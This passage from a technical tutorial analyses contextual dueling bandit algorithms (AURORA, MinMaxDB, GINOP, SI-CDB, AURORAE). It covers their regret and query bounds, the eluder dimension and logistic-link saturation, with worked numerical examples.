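A larger $\gamma_t$ makes the agent rely more on its estimates. The formula works because it ties regret to prediction error. Sekhari and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_t}\big[f^*(x_t,a^*,a)\big]\le\gamma_t\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim p_t}\Big[\big(f_t(x_t,a,b)-f^*(x_t,a,b)\big)^2\Big]+\frac{K}{\gamma_t}.$$

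If the drawn actions are much worse than the best one, the oracle must be making large errors on the pairs that the agent tends to draw. The expert judges those pairs, so the oracle can be corrected, and its total error is limited. The term $K/\gamma_t$ accounts for the loss from exploring, which remains even when the agent's estimates are perfect. In the example, this term is 0.15, and the actual average loss per action is 0.078.

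The drawback of drawing the two actions independently is that the agent can draw the same action twice. Under inverse gap weighting, about 72% of the queries compare the good reply with itself. By antisymmetry, every function predicts a difference of zero for such a pair, so no answer can remove a function from the version space. AURORA as written still counts these as queries, but a designer could skip them without changing the version space.

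Most of the computation goes into finding the candidates and the width. For functions that are linear in $d$ features, the version space is an ellipsoid, and finding both takes time roughly proportional to $dK$ per round. For a more general convex class, Sekhari and colleagues search the version space, for each action, for a function that ranks it above all the others, alternating between a weighted regression and gradient steps. Neural networks require a different method for this step.

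### Asking in every round

AURORA's second sampling method takes its general form, which handles preferences that need not come from hidden values, from an earlier algorithm, MinMaxDB. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) presents MinMaxDB, which has no version space or test for whether to ask, so it queries in every round.

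MinMaxDB also allows circular preferences, so it measures regret relative to the action that would do best against the agent's random choice in that round. An agent has zero regret by this measure if it draws its actions from a von Neumann winner, a distribution over actions that no action beats on average.

The oracle predicts the difference for every pair, and the agent then finds probabilities that satisfy the following condition for every action $i$:

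$$\sum_b f_t(x_t,i,b)\,p_t(b)+\frac{2}{\gamma\,p_t(i)}\le\frac{5K}{\gamma}.$$

The sum is the oracle's predicted margin for $i$ against an action drawn from $p_t$. If it is large, the agent is showing a promising action too rarely. The fraction allows for prediction errors. It grows as $p_t(i)$ shrinks, because the agent collects little data that could correct an underestimate of an action it rarely shows. The right-hand side is an upper bound on their total.

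Saha and Krishnamurthy derive the fraction by imagining an opponent who chooses the true preferences after seeing the agent's probabilities. The opponent's score is the agent's regret minus a penalty, which is $\gamma/4$ times the squared prediction error, averaged over the pairs the agent might draw. If the opponent chooses preferences that make the oracle underrate $i$, the regret rises in proportion to the error, while the penalty rises with the square of the error and with the probability of showing $i$. The most the opponent can gain this way is therefore proportional to $1/(\gamma\,p_t(i))$.

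Suitable probabilities always exist if $\gamma$ is at least $2K$. If the opponent had to choose a distribution over actions first, the agent could copy it. By antisymmetry, two draws from the same distribution have an expected difference of zero, so the predicted margin would be zero. The minimax theorem, a standard result on two-player games, implies that the agent can do equally well when it moves first. The agent also mixes in the uniform distribution with weight $K/\gamma$ to keep the fraction finite. The proof requires this weight to be at most one half, which gives the condition $\gamma \geq 2K$.

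In the example, with A as the estimate and $\gamma=20$, the limit is 0.75. Even equal probabilities satisfy it, since their highest total is 0.67. With $\gamma=100$, the limit falls to 0.15 and equal probabilities fail, because by the oracle's predictions the good reply beats a random draw by 0.37, which is already above the limit. The agent then has to show the good reply more often.

With the constants as printed, inverse gap weighting doesn't always satisfy this condition when hidden values exist, though Sekhari and colleagues present it as a solution. The probabilities in the table give totals of 0.78 for the middling reply and 1.08 for the poor one, both above 0.75. The guarantee doesn't depend on this, because Sekhari and colleagues prove the inequality for inverse gap weighting separately.

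MinMaxDB needs no search through a function class beyond what the oracle does, and it finds the probabilities in time polynomial in the number of actions. It therefore takes less computation than AURORA when the class is complicated. But it makes a query even when it draws the same action twice.

### Picking both actions together

GINOP, the 2026 algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses both actions in one step instead of drawing them separately. It has a single fixed set of actions and no contexts, and it picks the pair with the highest score:

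$$(a_t,b_t)=\arg\max_{a,b}\ \hat r_t(a)+\hat r_t(b)+\omega_t(a,b).$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the value function that best fits all the answers so far under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The first two terms favour pairs with high estimated values, which keeps regret low. The last term, $\omega_t(a,b)$, is the most that any two plausible functions differ in their estimates of the value gap between $a$ and $b$. A function is plausible if its total logistic loss is within a set margin of the best fit's loss.

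GINOP's exploration bonus measures how much we can learn from comparing two actions, so it is always zero when an action is compared with itself. In most bandit algorithms, the bonus instead adds up the uncertainty about each action's value. That sum can be large even when the difference between the two values is already well known, in which case comparing the actions would teach us little.

The next table gives GINOP's scores for the four functions, using A as the best fit. For all four functions, the middling reply paired with itself scores 1.0 and the poor reply paired with itself scores 0.4.

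| Pair | Sum of estimated values | Bonus, all four plausible | Score | Bonus, only A and C plausible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good and good | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | **1.8** |
| good and middling | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| good and poor | 1.1 | 1.4 | **2.5** | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| middling and poor | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

While all four functions are plausible, GINOP compares the good reply with the poor one, the pair on which the functions differ most. Once B and D are ruled out, it shows the good reply as both options. At that point it has stopped exploring, as AURORA has, but it still collects an answer in each round.

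The score also limits regret. Let $a^*$ be the best action and suppose the true function is plausible. The true lead of $a^*$ over $a_t$ is then at most the estimated lead plus $\omega_t(a^*,a_t)$. Since the chosen pair scores at least as high as the pair $(a^*,a_t)$,

$$r^*(a^*)-r^*(a_t)\le\hat r_t(b_t)-\hat r_t(a_t)+\omega_t(a_t,b_t).$$

The same reasoning with $b_t$ in place of $a_t$ gives

$$r^*(a^*)-r^*(b_t)\le\hat r_t(a_t)-\hat r_t(b_t)+\omega_t(a_t,b_t).$$

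Averaging the two lines cancels the estimated values, so the average loss of the pair is at most $\omega_t(a_t,b_t)$. The average loss can therefore be large only if the result of the comparison was uncertain.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP in simulations with 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, averaging the results over 20 runs. They used linear, kernel-based and neural models of the hidden values. GINOP had lower regret than the rival methods, though MR-LPF, which works in phases, came close in the kernel-based test. They did not compare GINOP with AURORA or MinMaxDB.

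### A greedy action and an optimistic rival

SI-CDB, which Zhang and colleagues also published in 2026, handles contexts and gives the two actions different jobs. It takes the value function $r_1$ that best fits the answers so far and shows the action $a_t$ that $r_1$ ranks best. It then searches over every action $b$ and every plausible function $r$ together, and picks as the rival the $b$ that maximises

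$$J_t(b,r)=2\,r(x_t,b)-r_1(x_t,b)-2\,r(x_t,a_t).$$

The terms with coefficients 2 and −2 together give twice the lead of the rival over $a_t$ under $r$. They reward a rival that might turn out to be better. The term with coefficient −1 subtracts the rival's current estimated value, which seems to penalise good rivals. Rewriting the objective shows what it does. Apart from a part that does not depend on $b$ or $r$, $J_t$ equals

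$$r_1(x_t,b)+2\Big[\big(r_1(x_t,a_t)-r_1(x_t,b)\big)-\big(r(x_t,a_t)-r(x_t,b)\big)\Big].$$

A rival's estimated value now counts in its favour. The bracketed term, which is counted twice, is the amount by which the current estimate may overstate the lead of $a_t$ over the rival. SI-CDB therefore tends to choose a rival whose estimated value is high or may be much too low.

When all four functions are plausible and A fits best, the rewritten score is 0.9 for the good reply (as its own rival), 2.1 for the middling reply (under B) and 3.0 for the poor reply (under D). The poor reply scores highest, so SI-CDB compares it with the good one, as GINOP does. When only A and C remain, the scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2 in the same order, so SI-CDB still shows the poor reply, although the good reply is best under both functions.

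Answers about the good and middling replies cannot distinguish A from C, so C could equally be the best fit. If it is, the two algorithms swap behaviors, with GINOP comparing the good reply with the poor one and SI-CDB showing the good reply twice. GINOP's bonus counts disagreement in either direction, while SI-CDB's counts only a possible improvement in the rival. Whether the best fit is A or C, one of the two algorithms keeps showing a reply that no plausible function ranks best. AURORA's candidate set excludes such replies.

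Zhang and colleagues chose the coefficients to make a proof work. Write $\Delta_r$ for the difference $r(x_t,a_t)-r(x_t,b_t)$ under a function $r$, $r_2$ for the function chosen along with the rival, and $r^*$ for the true function. If $r^*$ is plausible, the best action $a^*$ together with $r^*$ was available to the search, so $J_t(a^*,r^*)\le J_t(b_t,r_2)$. By the choice of $a_t$, $r_1(x_t,a^*)\le r_1(x_t,a_t)$. Combining the two inequalities gives, for the summed loss $R_t$ of the pair,

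$$R_t\le\big|\Delta_{r_1}-\Delta_{r^*}\big|+2\,\big|\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_{r_2}\big|.$$

The right-hand side no longer includes the best action, which the agent does not know. It includes only errors about the pair that the expert judged, and the expert's answers can correct those.

The bound also explains how the method handles saturation. The logistic link has a slope of 0.25 when two actions have equal value, but below 0.01 when their values differ by 5. When both errors in the bound are small, both actions must be close to the best and therefore close to each other, where the link is steep and answers are informative. If only $a_t$ were good, a poor rival could still make the answer nearly certain, so even a designer who cares only about the first action has a reason to choose a good rival.

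For linear value functions, if an ellipsoid replaces the set of plausible functions, the rule scores each rival by its estimated value plus a bonus that grows as its features differ more from those of $a_t$ in directions the agent has not yet learned about. CoLSTIM, an earlier algorithm for linear dueling bandits, picks its second action by a score of this form.

For general classes, SI-CDB has to refit its estimate to all past answers in every round and then search over actions and functions together. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting each fit from the previous one and alternately improving the rival and its function, but their guarantee assumes that the agent solves both the fit and the search exactly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also leave efficient computation for general classes to future work.

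## Estimating how many comparisons are needed

### One pair of actions

In the simplest case, an agent has to find the better of two replies to a single message. It asks the same question $n$ times and goes with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, limits the chance of a mistake. If the expert prefers the better reply with probability $p>1/2$, then

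$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong or tied})\le e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}.$$

This is at most 5% when $n$ is at least $\ln 20/\big(2(p-\tfrac12)^2\big)$. The table applies the formula to the two link functions.

| Difference in value | Better reply wins (logistic) | Answers needed, logistic | Answers needed, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 66.8% | 53 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 154 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 271 | 67 |
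| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,401 | 600 |

When the difference falls to a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.1, the number of answers rises about sixteenfold. For small differences the logistic link is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4, so $p-\tfrac12\approx\Delta/4$ and

$$n\approx\frac{8\ln 20}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{24}{\Delta^2}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative: for a difference of 0.4 it gives 154 comparisons, while a normal approximation gives about 67. But the number needed still grows as $1/\Delta^2$ for small $\Delta$, however the agent uses the answers. Suppose the agent only has to decide whether the good reply leads or trails by $\Delta$. Under the logistic link, each answer in the good reply's favour multiplies the odds that it leads by $e^{\Delta}$, and each answer against it divides them by the same factor. If the good reply does lead, favourable answers outnumber the others by only about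 $\Delta/2$ per question, so the log odds rise by about $\Delta^2/2$ per answer on average. These estimates assume independent answers, so repeatedly asking one person who remembers their earlier answers would not help.

The same reasoning limits regret. Each comparison of the two replies adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so identifying the better reply adds about $24/\Delta$. An agent that never identifies it has regret of at most $\Delta T$ over $T$ rounds. The smaller of these two amounts is at most $\sqrt{24T}$ for any gap $\Delta$.

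### The guarantee for AURORA

AURORA has to handle many contexts and actions, but its guarantee has the same shape. Sekhari and colleagues assume that the true preference function is in the class, that all functions in the class are transitive and antisymmetric, and that the best action in every context is unique and beats the others by at least $\Delta$. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

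$$\text{Regret}_T=\tilde O\!\left(\min\Big\{\sqrt{KT\beta},\ \frac{K^2\beta^2 d_\Delta}{\Delta}\Big\}\right),\qquad
\text{Queries}_T=\tilde O\!\left(\min\Big\{T,\ \frac{K^3\beta^3 d_\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions, $\beta$ is the threshold for the version space, and $d_\Delta$ is the eluder dimension of the function class at scale $\Delta$. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. If we also leave out $K$ and $\beta$, regret grows as $\min(\sqrt T, d/\Delta)$ and the number of queries as $\min(T, d^2/\Delta^2)$. The agent doesn't need to know $\Delta$ in advance.

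For linear functions of $m$ features, the oracle's excess loss grows in proportion to $m\log T$, so $\beta$ grows with $m$. The eluder dimension of this class is also roughly proportional to $m$. The full bound on queries therefore grows as $m^5$, but the short form leaves out some of this dependence and grows only as $m^2$.

### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure how often a class of functions can still surprise a learner. Write $z$ for a context together with a pair of actions. Then $z$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on earlier items $z_1,\dots,z_n$ if every two functions $f,f'$ in the class with

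$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(z_i)-f'(z_i)\big)^2}\le\epsilon$$

also satisfy $f(z)-f'(z)\le\epsilon$. In other words, functions that agree closely on the earlier items must agree on the new one. If some two functions break this rule, $z$ is $\epsilon$-independent of the earlier items. The $\epsilon$-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\epsilon'\ge\epsilon$, every item is $\epsilon'$-independent of the items before it. The definition that Sekhari and colleagues print lacks the square inside the sum, which would let positive and negative differences cancel, but their proof uses the squared form.

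In the earlier example with four functions, A and B differ by 0.4 on both the pair good and poor and the pair middling and poor. Their total distance on these two pairs is $\sqrt{0.16+0.16}\approx0.57$, but they differ by 0.8 on good and middling. A learner that has seen the first two pairs can therefore still be wrong about the third. For a single message, the eluder dimension of this class at scale 0.4 is 3, the number of different pairs. The same pair cannot count twice, because functions that agree on it will still agree when it is repeated.

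### Why the queries run out

The proof combines two facts. First, whenever the agent asks for a comparison, at least two candidates remain and the width of the version space is at least $\Delta$. Second, the functions in the version space cannot keep differing by that much.

Suppose the agent asks about $z$ while two functions in the version space differ on it by more than $\epsilon$. Each function is within a squared distance of $\beta$ from the oracle's predictions on earlier queries, so their squared distance from each other is at most $4\beta$. If $z$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on $L$ separate groups of earlier queries, the two functions must differ by more than $\epsilon^2$ in squared distance on each group, since otherwise they could not differ by more than $\epsilon$ on $z$. So $L$ is at most $4\beta/\epsilon^2$.

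Now collect all $N$ queries on which such a disagreement occurred, and sort them into groups by adding each new query to a group of which it is independent. No group can hold more than $d_\epsilon$ queries. Some query must therefore depend on at least $N/d_\epsilon-1$ groups, and combining the two limits gives

$$N\le\left(\frac{4\beta}{\epsilon^2}+1\right)d_\epsilon.$$

One complication is that the width describes the pair with the largest disagreement, while AURORA draws its pair at random. As long as it draws uniformly, it hits the widest pair with a probability of at least $1/K^2$, which adds a factor of $K^2$. If the switch stays at 0 for the whole run, so that the agent always draws uniformly, Sekhari and colleagues obtain

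$$\text{Queries}_T\le\frac{10K^2\beta\,d_\Delta}{\Delta^2}+8K^2\log\frac1\delta.$$

This bound is linear in the eluder dimension. The higher powers in the theorem come from runs in which the switch changes to 1. That can happen only if $T$ is at most of the order of $K^3\beta^3d_\Delta^2/\Delta^2$, and the proof then bounds the number of questions by $T$. For a fixed problem and a long enough run, the linear bound applies. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on the eluder dimension can be improved in general.

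Other work on actively chosen comparisons also suggests a linear dependence on dimension, though its guarantee covers only the final policy, not the regret during learning. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) presents Neural-ADB, which estimates hidden values with a neural network. After $T$ comparisons, the largest shortfall of its learned policy in any context is of the order of $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$, where $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension of the features. This improves on earlier algorithms by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d\log T}$. If every context has a gap of at least $\Delta$, a policy with a shortfall below $\Delta$ always picks the best action, so about $\tilde d/\Delta^2$ comparisons are enough.

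### Contexts with nearly equal actions

A single message with two equally good replies makes the uniform gap zero, and the second half of each minimum in Theorem 1 is then useless. Theorem 3 replaces the uniform gap with a threshold $\epsilon$. Let $T_\epsilon$ be the number of rounds in which the best action leads the second-best by $\epsilon$ or less. Then, again with probability at least $1-\delta$,

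$$\text{Regret}_T=\tilde O\!\left(\min\Big\{\sqrt{KT\beta},\ \min_{\epsilon>0}\Big(T_\epsilon\beta+\frac{K^2\beta^2d_\epsilon}{\epsilon}\Big)\Big\}\right),$$

$$\text{Queries}_T=\tilde O\!\left(\min\Big\{T,\ \min_{\epsilon>0}\Big(\frac{T_\epsilon^2\beta}{K}+\frac{K^3\beta^3d_\epsilon^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big)\Big\}\right).$$

AURORA runs unchanged and never uses $\epsilon$, so the bound holds for every threshold, including the one that gives the smallest total. Suppose the two best replies are within 0.01 of each other for 100 messages, and the gap is 0.4 for all other messages. Under Theorem 1, the factor $1/\Delta^2$ is at least 10,000. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the factor becomes $1/\epsilon^2$, which is about 11, and the 100 messages with small gaps are counted separately.

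The number of close calls, $T_\epsilon$, appears squared in the query bound, so once it reaches the order of $\sqrt T$, the bound is no better than asking in every round. The square again comes from runs in which the switch changes. If the switch stays at 0, each close call adds at most one query, for a total of at most $T_\epsilon$.

### What no method can beat

Sekhari and colleagues also prove lower bounds, by turning an ordinary bandit problem with rewards of 0 or 1 into a comparison problem. A learner can generate a comparison by playing two actions and picking the one with the higher reward, breaking ties at random. If the actions have probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 of giving reward 1, the first wins outright 45% of the time and ties 50% of the time, so it wins 70% of comparisons after ties are broken. The linear link gives the same probability for a reward difference of 0.4. Any method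 that learns from comparisons can therefore solve the bandit problem, so the known lower bounds for bandits apply to it too.

Theorem 2 has two parts:

- For every algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of the order of $\sqrt{KT}$.
- For every algorithm whose regret never exceeds the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, there is a problem with gap $\Delta=\sqrt{K/T}$ on which regret is at least of the order of $K/\Delta$ and the number of queries is at least of the order of $K/\Delta^2$.

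At that gap, $K/\Delta^2$ equals $T$, so the problem in the second part gets harder as $T$ grows. A theorem in the appendix covers a fixed gap. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$ on all problems, then for any gap $\Delta$ there is a problem on which it needs at least on the order of $K/\Delta^2$ queries once $T$ is large enough.

AURORA's dependence on $T$ and $\Delta$ is therefore the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. Its dependence on the number of actions may not be, since the upper bound on queries contains $K^3$ and the lower bound only $K$. The lower bounds do not include the eluder dimension, so they don't show whether the $d^2$ in the query bound is necessary.

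### Rates are not budgets

A designer can estimate how many labels to pay for by putting numbers into Theorem 1. Suppose there are a million rounds, a 5% risk of failure, the logistic link and the four functions from the example, with $\ln 4$ as the oracle's excess loss. The curvature $\alpha$ of the logistic loss is at least 0.197 for differences between −1 and 1, and the threshold formula gives $\beta\approx3{,}780$. Removing function D, the last alternative to be eliminated, then takes about 7,700 comparisons of the good and middling replies, compared with roughly 5,000 under the linear link.

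An actual run would make even more queries. The switch changes to 1 after 21 queries, and the agent then mostly pairs the good reply with itself. If the oracle's predictions are correct, the expected total is about 43,000 queries, of which about 7,000 compare two different replies.

The theorem's bounds are far higher. With the constants from the proof, a gap of 0.4 and an eluder dimension of 3, the second term in the query bound is over $5\times10^{18}$. The bound is the smaller of this term and $T$, so it equals one million, which is simply the most the agent could ask at one query per round. The regret bound is about 32 million, although no agent can lose more than 2 million in a million rounds. These figures are calculated from the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper.

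Why does AURORA need 7,700 comparisons when Hoeffding's inequality gives 154? For one pair, the number of answers is about 24 divided by a squared difference. For AURORA it is about 3,780 divided by a squared difference, so the numerator is nearly 160 times as large. Part of the increase buys a stronger guarantee. The 154 answers settle one question about one pair, while AURORA's threshold has to keep the true function in the version space in every round at once, for any sequence of contexts. But this accounts for a factor of only about 2.3, because the number of rounds enters through a double logarithm. The remaining factor of about 67 comes from loose constants in the proof. The size of the function class hardly matters here, since it contributes 28 of the 3,780. (The squared differences also favour AURORA: D is wrong by 0.7 about a pair whose true difference is 0.4.)

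The bounds are better suited to predicting how the number of comparisons changes with the problem than to setting that number for a particular task. They show that halving the gap will eventually require about four times as many comparisons, and that a longer run adds few comparisons once the agent has ruled out the alternatives. To find the actual number, a designer would have to run simulations or a pilot study.

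### When answers become too predictable

A large difference between two actions makes it easy to tell which is better but hard to tell by how much. Under the logistic link, the information one answer gives about the size of a difference equals the slope of the link at that difference. The next table uses this to estimate how many answers are needed to measure a difference with a standard error of 0.5.

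| Difference in value | Better action wins | Slope of the link | Answers needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

This is saturation, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a case in which the learner's estimate can be far from the truth while both predict nearly the same answers. The agent doesn't need the exact difference in value to choose between these two actions, but it may need it to predict the values of other actions. Proofs that treat all pairs alike also have to allow for the least informative pair.

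The usual measure of the problem is the constant

$$\kappa=\sup_{a,b}\frac{1}{\phi'\big(r^*(a)-r^*(b)\big)},$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the link. If values lie between $-S$ and $S$, two actions can differ by $2S$, and $\kappa$ can reach about $e^{2S}$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues note that it already exceeds 22,000 at $S=5$.

AURORA's guarantee has the same weakness, which is easy to miss because the preference function stays between −1 and 1. The guarantee gets worse when the expert is more reliable, even though the problem gets easier. Suppose the link becomes $\phi(5d)$ for the logistic $\phi$, so that the expert prefers the good reply to the middling one 88% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality then requires only 11 answers instead of 154. But the smallest curvature of the loss drops from 0.197 to 0.033, and $\beta$, which contains $1/\alpha^2$, rises from about 3,780 to about 107,000.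 Removing function D would then take more than 217,000 comparisons.

### Removing κ from the main term

Three earlier algorithms for linear hidden values, MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB, have regret bounds of order $\kappa m\sqrt T$ for $m$ features. GINOP and SI-CDB, the two algorithms from 2026, remove $\kappa$ from the term that grows with $\sqrt T$, even for general classes of value functions. Both rely on the agent eventually comparing good actions with each other, where the link is steep.

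Ben Yahmed and colleagues redefine the eluder dimension so that a pair counts as a surprise only if the squared error in its predicted difference, multiplied by the slope of the link at the true difference, exceeds $\epsilon^2$. A large error on a saturated pair then has little weight, because it barely changes the predicted answer. They cite a 2025 result by Bakhtiari and co-workers that the original eluder dimension necessarily grows with $\kappa$ in models of this type.

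Regret does not contain these weights, so the proof has to remove them. When the best action faces itself, the difference is zero and the slope is 1/4. The slope for another pair can be smaller only if its two values differ, and the pair's average regret is then at least half the difference. Replacing the pair's slope with 1/4 therefore adds an error that is small whenever regret is small. The result is an inequality of the form

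$$\text{Regret}_T\le A_T+B_T\sqrt{\text{Regret}_T},\qquad\text{which implies}\qquad \text{Regret}_T\le 2A_T+B_T^2.$$

The term $A_T$ grows with $\sqrt T$ but does not contain $\kappa$. The term $B_T^2$ does contain it. Write $D$ for the new eluder dimension and $N$ for the covering number, which measures the size of the class by counting how many functions are enough to approximate all the others. GINOP's bound is then

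$$\text{Regret}_T=\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{4T\,D\log N}+\kappa\,D^2\log N\Big).$$

For $m$ linear features it becomes $2m\sqrt T+\kappa m^3$.

Zhang and colleagues instead split the rounds into two groups. In the first, both value functions that SI-CDB uses to pick its pair predict the difference between the chosen actions to within $u$. The regret of the pair is then at most $3u$, so the true difference is at most $3u$ and the predicted ones at most $4u$. At differences this small, the link is steep enough for answers to be informative. In the second group, at least one prediction is off by more than $u$. The proof must use the smallest slope for these rounds, but it also shows that there cannot be many of them. Because $u$ appears only in the proof, the bound holds for the best choice of $u$. For linear values, the bound is of order $m\sqrt{ST}+\kappa^2m^2S^2$.

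The terms that still contain $\kappa$ are called lower-order because they grow at most logarithmically with $T$ in the linear case, but they can still be large. The table shows the three bounds for $S=5$ and $m=10$, without constants and logarithms.

| | Term that grows with √T | Remaining term | Rounds until the first term is larger | Rounds until the bound beats the older one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
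| Older linear methods | 220,000 √T | none | – | – |
| GINOP | 20 √T | 2.2 × 10⁷ | about 10¹² | about 10⁴ |
| SI-CDB | 22 √T | 1.2 × 10¹² | about 3 × 10²¹ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

GINOP's bound becomes tighter than the older one early on, but its remaining term is the largest part of it for about a trillion rounds. Values between −5 and 5 already limit the average loss to 10 per round, so GINOP's bound becomes informative only after about two million rounds. SI-CDB has a larger remaining term, but it handles changing contexts, which GINOP does not.

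### GINOP's experiments

In the linear tests of the 2,000-round simulations described earlier, Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared GINOP with MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB, using 10, 15 and 20 features and values between −2 and 2. The kernel-based test used the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local peaks and valleys. The neural test used a cosine of a linear function and compared GINOP with two methods, using neural networks with two hidden layers. The paper reports the results as regret curves, without a table of values. MR-LPF came close to GINOP in the kernel-based test and is the only rival whose bound also avoids $\kappa$ in the main term.

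Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute GINOP's lower regret to their treatment of saturation, but the bounds do not support that explanation for a run of this length. With $S=2$, $\kappa$ is at most about 57, which is mild saturation. For 10 features and 2,000 rounds, GINOP's main term is about 900 and its remaining term about 57,000, while the older bound is about 25,000. The remaining term and the older bound both exceed 8,000, the most any agent could lose in the test. GINOP's guarantee is therefore weaker than its rivals' here, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Its lower regret might come from choosing both actions together, or from the rivals' exploration parameters, which follow cautious theoretical values. A test with larger $S$ and much longer runs would show whether GINOP's regret stops depending on $\kappa$.

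### Comparisons against rewards

The claim by Ben Yahmed and colleagues that comparisons are as statistically efficient as rewards is well supported as a statement about rates in very long runs. For linear values, GINOP's main term matches both a lower bound of order $m\sqrt T$ for dueling bandits and the known rate for learners that see rewards. Zhang and colleagues reach the same dependence on $m$ and $T$ with a different algorithm. The construction behind Theorem 2 also implies that, under the linear link, comparisons cannot be more informative than rewards of 0 or 1, because a learner who sees two such rewards can always turn them into a comparison.

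Two methods with the same rate can need very different numbers of observations, because the rate omits constants. When two actions have nearly equal value, one comparison under the logistic link gives an estimate of their difference with a variance of about 4. Observing both rewards, each with noise of standard deviation $s$, gives a variance of $2s^2$. One pair of rewards is therefore as informative as about $2/s^2$ comparisons, which is 2 when $s=1$ and 200 when $s=0.1$.

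The claim is most convincing for tasks in which rewards would be about as noisy as the expert's answers and no action is much better than another. Precise rewards, if available, will usually be far more useful than the same number of comparisons. When values are widely spread, the term containing $\kappa$ makes the guarantee uninformative for runs of any practical length, even if the algorithm does well in them.

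## Extending the method to tasks of several steps

The bounds so far apply to one-step problems. Sekhari and colleagues handle tasks of several steps with AURORAE, which treats an episode of $H$ steps as $H$ contextual bandits in a row.

### One learner for each step

AURORAE creates $H$ copies of AURORA. Each copy has its own function class, regression oracle and version space, and is responsible for one step of the episode. At step $h$, the agent does the following:

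1. It passes the current state to copy $h$.
2. Copy $h$ returns two actions and decides whether to ask about them.
3. If it asks, the expert compares the two actions, and only copy $h$ learns from the answer.
4. The agent executes one of the two actions, each with probability one half, and passes the resulting state to copy $h+1$.

The expert judges each action by its value-to-go under the expert's own policy $\pi_e$, so copy $h$ has to learn the difference in value-to-go between actions at step $h$. These differences don't depend on the later copies, which change as they learn, so an answer from the first episode is still valid in the last. The states that copy $h$ sees do change, because the earlier copies act differently as they learn. AURORA's guarantee still applies, because it holds for any sequence of contexts, even one chosen by an opponent.

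### Theorem 4

The theorem needs the same assumptions as before at every step, including the gap. In every state and at every step, one action must have a higher value-to-go under the expert's policy than any other, by at least $\Delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Regret}_T\le\tilde O\!\left(H\min\Big\{\sqrt{KT\beta},\ \frac{K^2\beta^2d_\Delta}{\Delta}\Big\}\right)-\text{Adv}_T,$$

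$$\text{Queries}_T\le\tilde O\!\left(H\min\Big\{T,\ \frac{K^3\beta^3d_\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\}\right).$$

Here $T$ counts episodes, and regret is the shortfall against the expert's policy. The subtracted term is

$$\text{Adv}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{x_h\sim\pi_t}\Big[\max_a A_h^{\pi_e}(x_h,a)\Big],$$

where $x_h\sim\pi_t$ means that the agent's policy in episode $t$ determines which states occur. The term adds up how much the best single departure from the expert's policy would gain in each of those states.

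The query bound follows because $H$ copies make at most $H$ times as many queries as one. The threshold $\beta$ rises slightly, because requiring all $H$ guarantees to hold at once puts a factor of $H$ inside its logarithm.

### Deriving the regret bound

The regret bound relies on the performance difference lemma, which compares two policies one step at a time. For any policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any first state $x_0$,

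$$V_0^{\pi}(x_0)=V_0^{\pi'}(x_0)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[A_0^{\pi'}(x_0,a_0)+A_1^{\pi'}(x_1,a_1)+\dots+A_{H-1}^{\pi'}(x_{H-1},a_{H-1})\Big].$$

The states and actions in the brackets come from running $\pi$, but each advantage assumes that $\pi'$ takes over after the action.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives a short proof in its appendix. Let $W_h$ be the value of following $\pi$ for the first $h$ steps and $\pi'$ from then on. Then $W_0$ is the value of $\pi'$ and $W_H$ is the value of $\pi$, so the difference between their values is the sum of the changes $W_{h+1}-W_h$. The policies with values $W_{h+1}$ and $W_h$ act identically until step $h$, where the first takes the action of $\pi$ and the second takes the action of $\pi'$. Both follow $\pi'$ afterwards, so the change is the expected advantage of $\pi$'s action in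 the state that $\pi$ has reached.

To apply the lemma, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy $\pi_t$ and $\pi'$ the expert's policy. The loss of copy $h$ is the amount by which the executed action falls short of the best one, as judged by the expert's continuation:

$$L_h=\max_b Q_h^{\pi_e}(x_h,b)-Q_h^{\pi_e}(x_h,a_h).$$

The advantage of the executed action is the largest available advantage minus this loss. Substituting this into the lemma and rearranging gives

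$$V_0^{\pi_e}(x_0)-V_0^{\pi_t}(x_0)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[L_h]-\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\max_b A_h^{\pi_e}(x_h,b)\Big].$$

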